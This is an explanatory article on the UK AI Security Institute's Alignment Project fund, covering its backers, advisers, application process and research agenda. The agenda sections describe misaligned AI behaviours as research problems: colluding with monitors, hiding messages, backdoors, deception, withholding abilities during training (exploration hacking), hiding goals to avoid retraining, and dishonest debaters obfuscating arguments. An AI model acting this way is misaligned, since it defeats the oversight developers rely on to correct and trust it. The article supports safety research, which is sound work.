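# The Alignment Project: the UK AI Security Institute's international fund for alignment research

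## What the fund is, who pays for it and where it stands

The Alignment Project is a grant programme for research on AI alignment, the problem of designing AI systems that do not attempt actions their developers and users would not want. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the British government, launched it on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million from governments, technology companies, investors and philanthropies. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, and AISI announced 60 projects in eight countries that would share it. AISI promised a second round for the summer of 2026. By August it no longer expected to run one that year, and leading members of the team behind the first round had founded a research nonprofit.

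### Alignment, control and AISI

AI control, a field closely related to alignment, aims to prevent an AI system from causing serious harm even if it tries to. Suppose a company gives an AI agent access to its servers to fix software. Alignment researchers try to produce an agent that would never try to plant a back door. Control researchers assume the agent might try and look for ways to stop it, such as a second program that monitors the agent.

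The fund pays for research on both control and alignment. The UK government's official grant notice, *The Alignment Project*, lists two priority questions: how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them (control), and how to design systems that do not attempt such actions (alignment). AISI often uses "alignment" loosely to cover both, which is why a fund with this name includes control research.

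Control is closer to everyday practice than alignment. Geoffrey Irving, who was AISI's chief scientist when the fund launched, recalls in *Reflections on AISI* (2026) that no developer had such defences in place when AISI began its control research, so the researchers simulated defences and attacked them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since started using monitors of this kind. Irving thinks no single approach to alignment is all that likely to work.

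The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It is best known for testing advanced models. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in such models before their release, but also points out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on goodwill. Some of the companies whose models it tests, including OpenAI and Anthropic, now also back the fund.

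The AI Security Institute's *Grants* page describes two smaller schemes that came before the Alignment Project. The Systemic Safety Grants went to 20 projects. The Challenge Fund opened in March 2025 and pays up to £200,000 a project, compared with the Alignment Project's usual maximum of £1 million.

### Why AISI wanted a public fund

In the launch press release, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, Irving called alignment urgent and under-resourced, and said that progress on it was too slow compared with the pace of AI development. On the fund's site, the AI Security Institute (AISI) argues that present methods for training and controlling AI are probably not good enough for more capable systems, and that small experiments already give signs that advanced AI could work against its intended objectives. AISI does not expect one discipline to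 solve this, so it wanted the fund to draw in people from fields such as cognitive science and information theory. The government also made an economic argument, that distrust keeps people from adopting AI and that solving alignment would remove much of that distrust.

AI companies do alignment research themselves and have the most advanced models to do it on, but when OpenAI joined the coalition in 2026, it argued for funding researchers outside them. *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that companies like OpenAI are best placed for work that needs frontier models and a great deal of computing, but have no such advantage in much conceptual and theoretical work. It also argues that if today's dominant methods stop working as systems grow more capable, it will matter that other researchers were pursuing different ones.

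Irving makes the same point more bluntly. When he left Google DeepMind for AISI, he believed that most of the safety research he wanted to do belonged inside an AI company, and he now calls that "a bad take". He thinks the companies' safety teams have settled on a fairly narrow range of strategies, partly because of what the companies are good at and partly through "a dose of groupthink". OpenAI and Irving both had something to gain from the argument, since OpenAI was announcing a gift and Irving was about to start an independent nonprofit. But Irving was also correcting his own earlier view, and OpenAI was conceding a limit to what companies like itself do well.

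### The launch and the three kinds of support

Nine organisations joined AISI at the start. Two were Canadian: the Canadian AI Safety Institute and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which channels the Canadian money. Two were British public funders, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Two were companies, the cloud computing provider Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The others were Halcyon Futures; Schmidt Sciences, a nonprofit founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt; and the Safe AI Fund, run by a former president of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator.

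The UK government announced three kinds of support:

- Grants of up to £1 million for researchers in any relevant discipline. The usual minimum was £50,000, and the coalition left itself room to go above £1 million.
- Computing, in the form of up to £5 million in AWS credits, so that academics could run experiments they could not otherwise afford.
- Venture capital from private investors, for companies that want to sell alignment tools.

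The AI Security Institute (AISI) explained in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), its answers for applicants, that a for-profit company may receive venture capital in exchange for a stake. Universities and nonprofits typically receive grants and give up no equity. AISI said it would give details on timing later. When the government described the fund in February 2026, it mentioned grants, computing and mentoring from AISI's scientists but not venture capital, although AISI's own site still listed it in August. The public announcements do not identify any venture capital investment.

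### Who pays what

OpenAI, Microsoft and four other organisations joined the coalition on 20 February 2026, the last day of the AI Impact Summit in India. The UK government announced this in a press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The other four were the AI Safety Institute in Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* put the new money at £12 million. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million ($7.5 million) of that, about a fifth of the £27 million total.

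OpenAI said its grant did not create a separate programme or influence how AISI selected projects. In the first round, the money allowed the coalition to fund more of the proposals that had already been vetted.

Canada is the other backer whose contribution is public in any detail. The Government of Canada (2025) announced C$1 million, or roughly £550,000 at the exchange rate it used. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, reports that the money went to four projects at Canadian universities, each with C$165,000 for one year and the chance of a second. The first year therefore costs C$660,000, and extending all four projects on the same terms would bring the total to C$1.32 million, more than the amount announced.

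The fund is partly a shared application process for several funders, and less of a single pool of money than the word "fund" suggests. In Canada, CIFAR funds its four projects through its own research programme, under the Alignment Project name. AISI told applicants that their funding agreement would be with "the funder(s)", and that some funders would accept companies while others might add their own scoring methods.

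The announcements give no sum for most of the other backers. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, a news report from July 2025, adds that Anthropic was to provide computing resources.

| Backer | Joined | Known contribution |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | July 2025 | Leads the fund and supplies expert staff; DSIT pays for AISI, but its share of the pot is not public |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute, through CIFAR | July 2025 | C$1 million |
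| Amazon Web Services | July 2025 | Up to £5 million in cloud credits |
| Anthropic | July 2025 | Computing, amount not public |
| Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund, UKRI, ARIA | July 2025 | No public figure |
| OpenAI | February 2026 | $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) |
| Microsoft | February 2026 | Funding, amount not public |
| Renaissance Philanthropy | February 2026 | Helps administer OpenAI's grant; no public figure of its own |
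| Australia's AI Safety Institute, AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures | February 2026 | No public figure |

The known sums add up to about £11 million, but only if the AWS credits count towards the total, which is not clear from the announcements. Well over half of the £27 million therefore has no public breakdown. British taxpayers presumably supply a good part of it, through AISI and perhaps UKRI and ARIA, but the amount is unknown.

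### Four totals for one fund

Sources give four different figures for the size of the fund. The oldest is £15 million, or "over £15 million". The Canadian government gave the most exact version, £15.9 million. Schmidt Sciences (2025) gave "up to $20 million", which is about the same amount.

In February 2026 the government described £27 million as "available", combining the original £15 million with £12 million in new support. By August 2026 AISI wrote on the fund's home page, *The Alignment Project*, that the first round had awarded over £27 million to over 60 projects, an average of about £450,000 each. Both figures probably refer to the same money, before and after AISI committed it. If the August wording is exact, the first round used all the available money and a second would have needed more. AISI has not published accounts that would settle this.

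The largest figure, £30 million, comes from people who used to work on the fund. For example, it appears in *Alex Holness-Tofts*, a short biography of the man who led the fund's strategy and operations, on the website of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The most likely explanation is that someone rounded up "over £27 million", though later contributions or support in kind could also explain the difference.

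### The advisers

Seven outside experts advise the fund. Yoshua Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, and Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at UC Berkeley, have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Zico Kolter heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and sits on OpenAI's board. Andrea Lincoln is a computer scientist at Boston University, and Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI control. Sydney Levine, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, and Marcelo Mattar, who teaches psychology and neural science at New York University, have backgrounds in the study of the mind.

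The AI Security Institute (AISI) says the advisers' role is to "guide the direction and research focus" of the fund. The government wrote in a February 2026 press release that the board leads the project, but this looks like loose drafting, since it wrote in the same release that AISI leads it. Neither description includes a vote on individual awards.

Their statements to AISI hint at the direction. Lincoln and Goldwasser both want provable guarantees, or mathematical proofs that a system will behave as intended. Lincoln's reason is that a safety measure has to hold up under optimisation pressure, because training pushes an AI system towards whatever scores well, including any loophole in the measure. Goldwasser's reason is that AI is an attractive target for attackers. Shlegeris makes more cautious claims about the danger, and hopes the research will clarify how severe the risks are as well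 as reduce them.

### How large the fund is

In 2025 the fund was large for its field. Transformer compared its opening budget of about $20 million with the roughly $12 million that, by Transformer's count, Open Philanthropy had put into technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. Open Philanthropy was then the biggest philanthropic funder of AI safety and, as Transformer disclosed, Transformer's own main funder. The comparison slightly overstates the fund's relative size, because it sets a one-off pot against a single year's giving. *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considered the fund less impressive because £15 million was presumably below Open Philanthropy's yearly spending on AI safety. The two assessments can both be right, since AI safety covers much more than technical alignment.

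Britain already had a bigger programme, Safeguarded AI, through which ARIA is seeking mathematical assurances about AI systems. ARIA had announced £59 million for it, nearly four times the Alignment Project's opening sum. All of these amounts are small next to what companies spend on building AI. When the £27 million was announced, Tom Quinn of the technology news site Digit questioned whether safety investment could keep up with the industry's growth.

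A single grant to a new organisation has since exceeded the Alignment Project's whole fund. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, granted $160 million to Resolution, the nonprofit that the former AISI staff had started. Of this, $108 million is firm and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. The firm part alone is three times the £27 million (about $36 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used in February) that AISI's coalition raised for 60 projects. Resolution's grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation.

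### The second round and the departures

When AISI announced the 60 awards, it wrote that applications for the next round would open "this summer", and the government made the same promise in its press release. In March 2026, the notice above AISI's *Our priority research areas* still gave summer 2026 as the expected date. By August, the notice on the fund's site had changed. AISI wrote that applications were closed and that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". It expected to run other academic grant programmes and directed readers to its grants page for news of them. AISI gave no reason in the notice and does not appear to have announced a second round since.

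The departures became public over the same months. In May 2026 Irving announced that he would leave AISI for family reasons, move back to the San Francisco Bay Area and start a nonprofit for alignment research. He called AISI his favourite job to date and said he had mixed feelings about leaving. He wrote that the friction of working inside government had in many ways eased. He said he would stay on as an adviser and hoped an experienced research director would take over his job.

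Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, both from AISI's alignment team, co-founded the new organisation. They first called it Sequent, then Resolution. The other founders, including the mathematician Daniel Murfet, came from Timaeus, a nonprofit that uses singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to study how neural networks learn. More members of the AISI team were due to join, and the founders hoped to employ 40 to 80 people within two years.

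The founders' published reasons are about the state of alignment research and include no complaint about AISI. They think superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could arrive within a few years, and that experimental work at AI companies is unlikely to give anyone good grounds for confidence before a company trains such a system. They want to combine theory with experiments and have AI systems do much of the research, which they believe takes more engineering and money than a small nonprofit can manage. They considered joining an AI company but decided against it, partly because it is easier to raise the alarm from outside. They also plan to pass on a small part of the Coefficient Giving grant to researchers elsewhere, so some of the fund's former staff will give out alignment grants again.

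The people who left had run the first round, but neither AISI nor the founders have linked their departure to the absence of a second. The fund running out of money would explain it at least as well. AISI has continued to work on alignment. In October 2026 it was still recruiting for its alignment team, with an opening for someone to lead work on the risks of AI agents, and was inviting expressions of interest from research directors.

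## The research the fund asked for

AISI published a research agenda alongside the fund to show applicants which problems it wanted solved. The agenda starts from the same two questions as the grant notice: how to stop AI systems that attempt harm, and how to design systems that do not attempt it. Applicants could also propose work that was not on AISI's list, as long as it addressed either question.

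### Eleven areas, sorted by discipline

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* has eleven areas, ordered roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. Each area has its own list of problems, and this section gives one example from each. The examples for cognitive science, interpretability and benchmarks come from an earlier agenda, which UK AISI's alignment team published in May 2025.

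- Information theory and cryptography: prove when an AI system can or cannot hide messages in its ordinary output.
- Computational complexity theory: work out when developers can defend a model against a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave.
- Economic theory and game theory: keep an AI system from colluding with the AI that monitors it.
- Probabilistic methods: estimate how likely a dangerous behaviour is when it is too rare to turn up in tests.
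- Learning theory: find out which training choices make a model more likely to become deceptive.
- Evaluation and guarantees in reinforcement learning (training by reward): prove that an agent cannot hold back its abilities during training to avoid unwanted changes.
- Cognitive science: design the process by which people settle disputed claims during AI training.
- Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model: use a model's internals to find the situations in which it would behave maliciously.
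- Benchmark design and evaluation: build a dataset that shows whether AI debaters really use arguments whose flaws neither side can find.
- Methods for post-training and elicitation: align models by training them to be consistent, without human labels.
- AI control: restrict what AI systems can do and have other models oversee them.

AISI sorted the problems by academic discipline because it wanted to recruit people from outside AI safety. It advised readers to skip to their own field. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025) refers to researchers "who may have never considered this topic before". In May 2025, the alignment team was already planning to break alignment proposals down until the gaps looked like ordinary problems in an existing field, then pay specialists in that field to work on them. The team thought the problems it already knew of could keep ten times as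 many theorists busy.

As part of the same effort, AISI organised an invite-only Alignment Conference in central London for 29–31 October 2025 and offered some travel support. Irving (2025) advertised it in *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, a post on a forum for users of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. He wanted more experts in complexity theory, learning dynamics and software verification to work on safety, including people new to the field. Verification experts, for example, could secure the software that safety measures run on, or write safety theorems in a form that a computer can check.

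The Alignment Project wrote in its introduction to the research agenda that it had deliberately chosen areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. It said it covered some areas in more detail because AISI's own teams and their collaborators had worked on them, which was why so many of the alignment questions were about debate.

### Debate and the hidden error

Debate also shows why AISI wanted complexity theorists. It is a method of scalable oversight, meaning it should let people or weaker AI systems judge work too hard for them to check directly. Irving proposed it in 2018 with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei. Two AI systems argue over a claim and keep narrowing the dispute until it is small enough for a human to judge.

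*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that writes a large change to a program. A second AI objects that one function returns a wrong value. The first AI traces the function step by step, the second disputes a single step that relies on a software library, and in the end they disagree only about which version of the library is installed. A person can quickly check the version without reading the rest of the code.

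The 2018 paper proved that a judge with little computing power can settle very complex questions this way, but the proof assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power. Real debaters' computing power is limited, and a dishonest debater can exploit that.

In a made-up example, a debater defends a false claim with a 100-step argument. One step contains an error, and neither debater knows which. A judge who checks one step at random has a 1% chance of finding the error. To have an even chance, the judge has to check 50 steps, and debate was supposed to spare the judge that kind of work. An honest argument with 100 sound steps looks almost the same, because all 100 steps would pass a check instead of 99.

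This is the obfuscated-arguments problem, which Barnes and Christiano described in *Debate update* in 2020 after experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. They found a general way to build such arguments. The dishonest debater repeatedly picks a subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. Eventually the argument contains several false subclaims that sound like something an honest debater would say. Barnes and Christiano could build such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and they had no fix.

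A mathematical version shows how both sides can know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. A quick test can show that a huge number is not prime. A dishonest debater can still claim that it has no factors, divide the smaller numbers into ranges and insist that no range contains one. To show which range does, the honest debater would have to find a factor, and widely used encryption relies on how hard that is.

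In an earlier solution by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, the debaters write out the whole argument in a form that a human can judge. This leaves nowhere to hide an error, but the debate can no longer focus on one small part of the argument.

### How prover-estimator debate works

Their 2025 protocol still zooms in on parts of the argument but gives the two AI systems different jobs. The prover makes the argument, and the estimator estimates how likely each part is to be true, without having to find the error.

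1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives its probability that the answer is yes. The prover can expect a small reward, which is larger the more the estimator agrees with it.
2. The prover bets on whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right. It then splits the claim into a few subclaims that together settle it.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims. Together these imply a new probability for the main claim.
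4. If the new probability differs from the old one in the direction the prover bet on, the prover gains in proportion to the gap and the estimator loses the same amount. If the prover bet on the wrong direction, it pays.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, which becomes the main claim of the next round. The stakes rise with every round.
6. In the last round, a human judges a claim small enough to check, and the human's verdict replaces the estimator's new probability.

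Suppose the estimator first gives the main claim a probability of 90%, but its probabilities for the subclaims imply only 60%. A prover that bet on "too high" wins the difference, 30 percentage points, multiplied by the stake for that round.

In the 100-step illustration, the estimator can give each step a 99% chance of being sound. The prover earns much only if it picks a step where that estimate is badly wrong, and it does not know of one. The step it picks is almost certainly sound, so the estimator is off by one percentage point and the prover earns almost nothing. Older forms of debate required the honest side to find the flaw, but here it can admit that it does not know where the flaw is.

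The theorem applies at equilibrium, when the prover has little to gain from changing its strategy, given an estimator that responds well to whatever it does. The prover then answers correctly with a probability above 1 − 5ε, where ε is an error tolerance chosen in advance. If ε is 1%, the prover is right on more than 95% of questions. This is an average over the questions used in training, so any particular answer could still be wrong.

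### What the theorem demands

The guarantee holds only if the prover knows the right answers to its own subclaims and its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. A number called ρ measures this stability. If every subclaim has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion can have at most a ρ% chance of being wrong.

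Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies find effective. The statement that most studies support the drug has a ρ of 4, because a sixth of all the studies could be flawed before the majority was in doubt. By the same definition, a chain of 100 steps that all have to hold has a ρ of 100.

An honest prover can lose if its argument is fragile, even when the argument is correct. If a dishonest estimator faces a correct 100-step argument, it can insist that exactly one step is wrong and give each step a 99% chance of being sound. It then rejects the conclusion completely while being off by only one percentage point on any step the prover might choose. The protocol does not need stability to keep false arguments from winning, so it errs on the side of rejecting true ones. When arguments are fragile, it still cannot tell an honest long argument from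 a dishonest one, which was the difficulty for Barnes and Christiano. Mathematical proofs are an obvious example of fragile arguments, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check them separately.

The conditions also have to hold for almost every question. For an argument five levels deep, with a ρ of 4 and an ε of 1%, the theorem allows each condition to fail on only about one question in 400,000.

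The estimator also needs more computing than the prover, and the theorem's upper limit on how much more grows very quickly with the number of subclaims in a round. One factor in that limit is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The paper calls the two sides' effort comparable because it treats the number of subclaims as small and fixed. The proof shows only that a good estimator exists. The procedure that constructs one would need access to the right answers, which takes an exponential amount of computing, so the theorem does not show whether ordinary training would find one.

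Guan and Hou (2026) tried to find out in *When Debate Fails*, which they describe as the first full training test of the protocol. They trained small language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, to debate multiple-choice questions about long texts, but it did not work. In the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% and the prover hardly changed. In a sample debate from a slightly larger model, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support.

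Guan and Hou blame a structural mismatch between the theory and how such models learn, and say the result does not refute the theory. They also list small models, shallow debates and the lack of deliberately obfuscated arguments as limitations. A prover that cannot split a claim sensibly does not meet the theorem's conditions, so the experiment is better evidence that the protocol is hard to train than that it fails.

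### What AISI asked applicants to fix

UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* turned most of these weaknesses into problems for applicants:

- Reduce the estimator's computing needs, or prove that nobody can.
- Find a better definition of stability, or a protocol that tolerates some fragile steps. Most real arguments have at least one.
- Work out how to tell whether pieces of evidence are independent. Stable arguments tend to rest on several separate pieces of evidence, and an AI could offer many that all come from one source.
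- Keep the prover from steering the debate towards questions that people reliably get wrong. Human judges share biases, so using more of them does not cancel the errors out.
- Stop debaters from withholding their best arguments so that training cannot reinforce them, a tactic called exploration hacking.
- Define honesty separately from correctness. If a question has no perfect answer, the theorem promises nothing, and AISI would like debate to return the model's best guess.

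Stability needed more work than AISI knew. The 2025 version of the main theorem, which applicants to the first round worked from, contained an error because it defined stability using the probability of a subclaim given other subclaims. Three computer scientists, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found the error and fixed it by using each subclaim's probability on its own. They became co-authors of the corrected July 2026 paper.

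Other researchers have since studied questions outside these gaps. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that an honest debater can still reveal information that it should not. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), a theory paper that the fund supported, turns to interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover.

### Problems from learning theory and economics

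Debate is meant to reward good behaviour during training, and learning theorists study whether that behaviour will last afterwards. As UK AISI's *Learning Theory* explains, training data determines what a model does only on the inputs the data contains, and infinitely many rules fit the same data but differ on other inputs. Suppose developers reward a model for honest answers, using only questions they can check. Both "be honest" and "be honest when someone can check" fit that data. Which rule the model learns depends on its inductive bias, meaning the preferences for some rules over others that come from its architecture, the training algorithm, the order of the data and other design choices.

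AISI asked which of these choices favour helpful behaviour over deceptive behaviour, and whether measurements during training could predict a sudden change in honesty. It also asked how quickly a model forgets its safety training when developers train it further. Some of the questions relate to debate, because a theorem about equilibrium is useful only if training gets close to one. AISI therefore wanted ways to detect a model that has got stuck away from equilibrium.

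Economists have long studied how to deal with someone whose interests differ from your own and who knows things you don't. UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* applies this research to AI systems that act strategically. The agenda cites a 2015 result by the economist Gabriel Carroll about an employer who does not know everything an employee could do. Under his assumptions, the best contract is linear, meaning it pays the employee a fixed share of the results.

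Developers of a capable AI system are in a similar position, because they may not know all the actions open to it. But Carroll assumed that the employee could not severely harm the employer, whereas developers worry about severe harm such as sabotage. AISI asked researchers to find the best arrangement when sabotage is possible and every precaution makes the AI less useful.

Developers can also change an AI system's goals by training it, a difference from employees that economists rarely have to consider. A system that knows this may hide its goals to avoid the change. AISI asked how that would affect debate.

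### The bet on asymptotic guarantees

The alignment team's agenda of May 2025 explains why AISI put so much weight on theory. The team wanted asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a training method will produce a system with some desired property given enough resources, such as good human data, training time and model capacity. It chose to start with honesty because a deceptive system could hide whatever its developers most need to know. An honest system could tell them whether a plan would cause harm and could help with further safety research.

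UK AISI presented asymptotic guarantees as a middle way between experiments on today's models and full formal verification. Experiments may reveal too little about much more capable models, and full formal verification, a mathematical proof about the finished system, may be too hard to achieve. An asymptotic guarantee is a proof about the training method, and researchers can test its assumptions on existing models.

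In the debate plan, the guarantee is part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular use. A developer would have to show four things:

- The training game rewards correct answers.
- The AI systems have actually learned to play it well.
- They will go on behaving the same way once in use.
- It is safe enough for them to be right most of the time.

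The prover-estimator theorem is about the game's rewards, while much of the learning theory in the fund's agenda is about whether the systems learn to play well and keep behaving the same way.

Being right most of the time may not be enough. Standard theory treats the remaining errors as random, but a capable system might choose when to make them. A model that gets one question in a thousand wrong is far more dangerous if it can choose which one. The team admitted that it was "currently far" from safety cases of this kind. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), AISI's worked example, concedes that the overall argument "is not strong with current techniques".

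### Whether theory can arrive in time

Five of the eleven areas are largely theoretical, which is unusual for a fund that AISI set up because alignment was lagging behind AI development. The theory may become useful too late. Debate, an oversight protocol, dates from 2018, and in October 2026 *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production. There is no public sign that eight years of theory have changed how anyone builds AI, though companies do not publish everything about how they train their models, and some may have used the protocols without saying so.

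In 2025, AISI answered that theory would be only one part of a safety case, alongside tests of a model's behaviour and study of its internals. The team planned its own experiments and asked others to check whether obfuscated arguments and unstable debates occur in practice. It also thought most of the problems were independent, so many people could work on them at once. One commenter on the agenda did not expect debate to work but thought many of the subproblems would be useful anyway. These points are a good answer to the charge that the agenda is too abstract, but a weaker one to concerns about timing, because more people working in parallel may still not finish before companies build far more capable systems.

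*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises the safety case method itself. Engineers in established safety-critical industries use a safety case to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life, whereas AI researchers have tended to write one after building a system, to justify releasing it. AISI's alignment team used its sketch early, to decide what to research, which answers part of the criticism. But the sketch deals more with whether training has produced a trustworthy model than with hazards in everyday use.

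Having AI systems do the alignment research could help make up for lost time. In May 2026, four AISI researchers, including Irving and Pfau, warned that this could go badly wrong even if the systems were not trying to sabotage anything. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much alignment research consists of judgement calls that people systematically get wrong. AI systems trained on human approval would make the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice, and so could produce a convincing assessment that a dangerous system is safe.

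Scalable oversight is supposed to help with this, but Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing protocols, including debate, can do it yet. Splitting a question into parts still leaves some that need difficult judgement. Combining the parts is also a problem, because debate was designed for deductive arguments, while a safety assessment combines many uncertain findings that may share the same weakness.

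Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten rely on the same assumption about how models behave, and that assumption is the only thing that could be wrong, that chance is still 20%.

AISI had asked applicants to work on this problem in 2025, under the heading of independent evidence, so the paper is more an admission that an important gap was still open than a change of mind. Bowkis and colleagues call for more research on oversight, including new protocols for correlated evidence and exercises in which one team hides errors in a set of papers and another tries to find them. Irving and Pfau are now continuing this work at Resolution.

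## How applicants were chosen and on what terms

Applications for the first round were open from 30 July to 10 September 2025. Applicants first sent in a short expression of interest, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) then invited the best to write a full proposal. AISI had introduced much the same process in March 2025 for its Challenge Fund, which was open only to universities and nonprofits. The Alignment Project also accepted companies.

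### Who could apply

Applicants first confirmed an eligibility statement. Each applicant had to be an academic institution that could receive money from its own country's research funding agency, a registered nonprofit, or a company. It also had to agree to due diligence, including checks on its legal registration and finances. Researchers of any nationality could apply, and a university could submit any number of different proposals.

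The AI Security Institute (AISI) required the lead applicant to have an employment contract with the organisation receiving the grant, lasting as long as the grant itself. Most PhD students therefore could not lead a project, although they could work on one. Independent researchers could also apply, and AISI would usually pair them with an organisation to receive and manage the money.

AISI was less encouraging to people changing careers, telling them that approval was less likely without evidence that they had delivered work "in the field". This seems to conflict with its invitation to researchers who had never considered alignment before, unless "the field" meant the one they came from.

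### The expression of interest

UK AISI's application form allowed 500 words for the problem and how the applicant would solve it, 500 for the planned results and timeline, and 200 for the budget. Applicants also listed up to five pieces of earlier relevant work and chose the research area that best fitted their proposal.

AISI scored the forms on five criteria:

- Relevance: the project fits the fund's aims and shows a clear understanding of the problem.
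- Feasibility: the plan is realistic for the time and money available.
- Innovation: the work goes beyond small improvements to what exists.
- Actionability: the project will produce something concrete that others can use, such as AI companies or regulators.
- Capability: the team has the skills and track record to deliver, and its budget is reasonable.

A proposal had to pass all five, so a brilliant idea could not make up for a weak team. AISI said it had no preference between theory and experiments, or between quick results and long-term ones. It accepted policy and governance research that fitted the fund's priorities. Asking for more money did not count against an applicant who could justify the amount.

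The Research Sponsors, AISI researchers who would later help the shortlisted teams, did this first round of scoring. AISI scheduled one week for it, having allowed two to four weeks for the same step in the Challenge Fund. There were more than 800 applications, and if every applicant had used the full 1,200 words, the sponsors would have had almost a million words to read that week. They may have started before the deadline, and AISI has not said whether it kept to the timetable.

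Unsuccessful applicants received no individual feedback. They could revise their proposals for a later round, but AISI has not opened one.

### From shortlist to decision

Shortlisted teams had about four weeks, until 15 October, to turn the form into a full proposal with a detailed budget. AISI matched each team with a Research Sponsor who knew the subject. The sponsor commented on scope, methods, risks and costs, and checked the proposal before submission. AISI later wrote that this work also covered each project's "theory of change", an account of how the research would lead to safer AI.

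A panel then assessed the full proposals and made recommendations, and a selection board made the final decisions. AISI kept sponsors off the panel to avoid what it called "advocacy bias", since someone who has spent a month improving a proposal will probably want it funded. Sponsors were also not allowed to tell applicants the result.

### The success rate

The AI Security Institute received its 800-odd applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60.

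| Stage | Proposals | Share of previous stage | Share of all applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expression of interest | More than 800 | – | 100% |
| Full proposal | 101 | At most 12.6% | At most 12.6% |
| Award | 60 | 59% | At most 7.5% |

The first stage was therefore by far the harder one. Of roughly 740 rejections, about 700 came before the independent panel saw anything.

The number of awards also depended on how much money the coalition had. At the average of about £450,000 a project, the original £15 million would have paid for around 33 projects, a success rate of close to 4%. The £12 million that arrived in February 2026 would cover the other 27. These estimates are rough because grants varied widely in size and computing credits may count towards the total.

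### Three months behind the timetable

AISI had planned to tell applicants the outcome between 5 and 19 November 2025. It announced the awards on 20 February 2026, three months after the later date.

Grantees learned of their awards before the public did, but it isn't clear how long before. The ELLIS Institute (2026), a research institute in Tübingen, Germany, announced its grant on 10 February, ten days before AISI published anything. AISI has not explained the gap. It may have been waiting for new money, since it could hardly have confirmed the extra projects that OpenAI paid for until it knew the money was coming. The government may also have delayed the news for the AI Impact Summit.

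### What the grants cover

Grants normally ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and covered all eligible costs. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* lists salaries, materials, small equipment, software licences, cloud computing and travel as eligible. An organisation could also claim overheads such as rent and administration, either by calculating them or by adding a flat 20% of its labour costs, which required no further paperwork.

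The grants did not cover lobbying, staff training, equipment for long-term use, the cost of setting up a new organisation or contingency costs. Excluding contingency costs matters most to teams outside Britain, because they had to convert their budgets into pounds at the exchange rate on the day they applied, and AISI paid them in pounds. If the pound fell afterwards, they had to cover the shortfall themselves.

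AISI paid monthly in arrears, after the grantee had reported on its progress. A project that spends £50,000 a month therefore has to find at least the first £50,000 itself. A large university can do this easily, but a small nonprofit may struggle. AISI said it might make one payment in advance in exceptional cases.

The funding agreement was typically not negotiable. It was with the organisation, not the researcher, so it would end if the lead researcher moved to another university. If a team could not finish its project, the funders could stop paying or ask for some of the money back. Reporting requirements varied with the size and length of the project. AISI expected most grantees to have a monthly call with their Research Sponsor, and all grantees had to submit a final report.

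### Who owns and publishes the results

Grantees own whatever they invent with the money. In return, they give the Alignment Project a worldwide licence to use it for free and to pass that right on to others. A university could still sell a monitoring tool it had developed, but it could not charge the fund or anyone the fund had passed the licence to. AISI's answers to applicants set no limit on who could receive the licence. Several AI companies back the fund, so a grantee who hoped to sell to such companies would have good reason to ask whether they could receive it.

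AISI left publication terms to be settled case by case and told applicants to check with the funder before releasing results. It said the rules could depend on who provided the money. Standard grant rules would generally apply, but private investors might want to protect commercial information.

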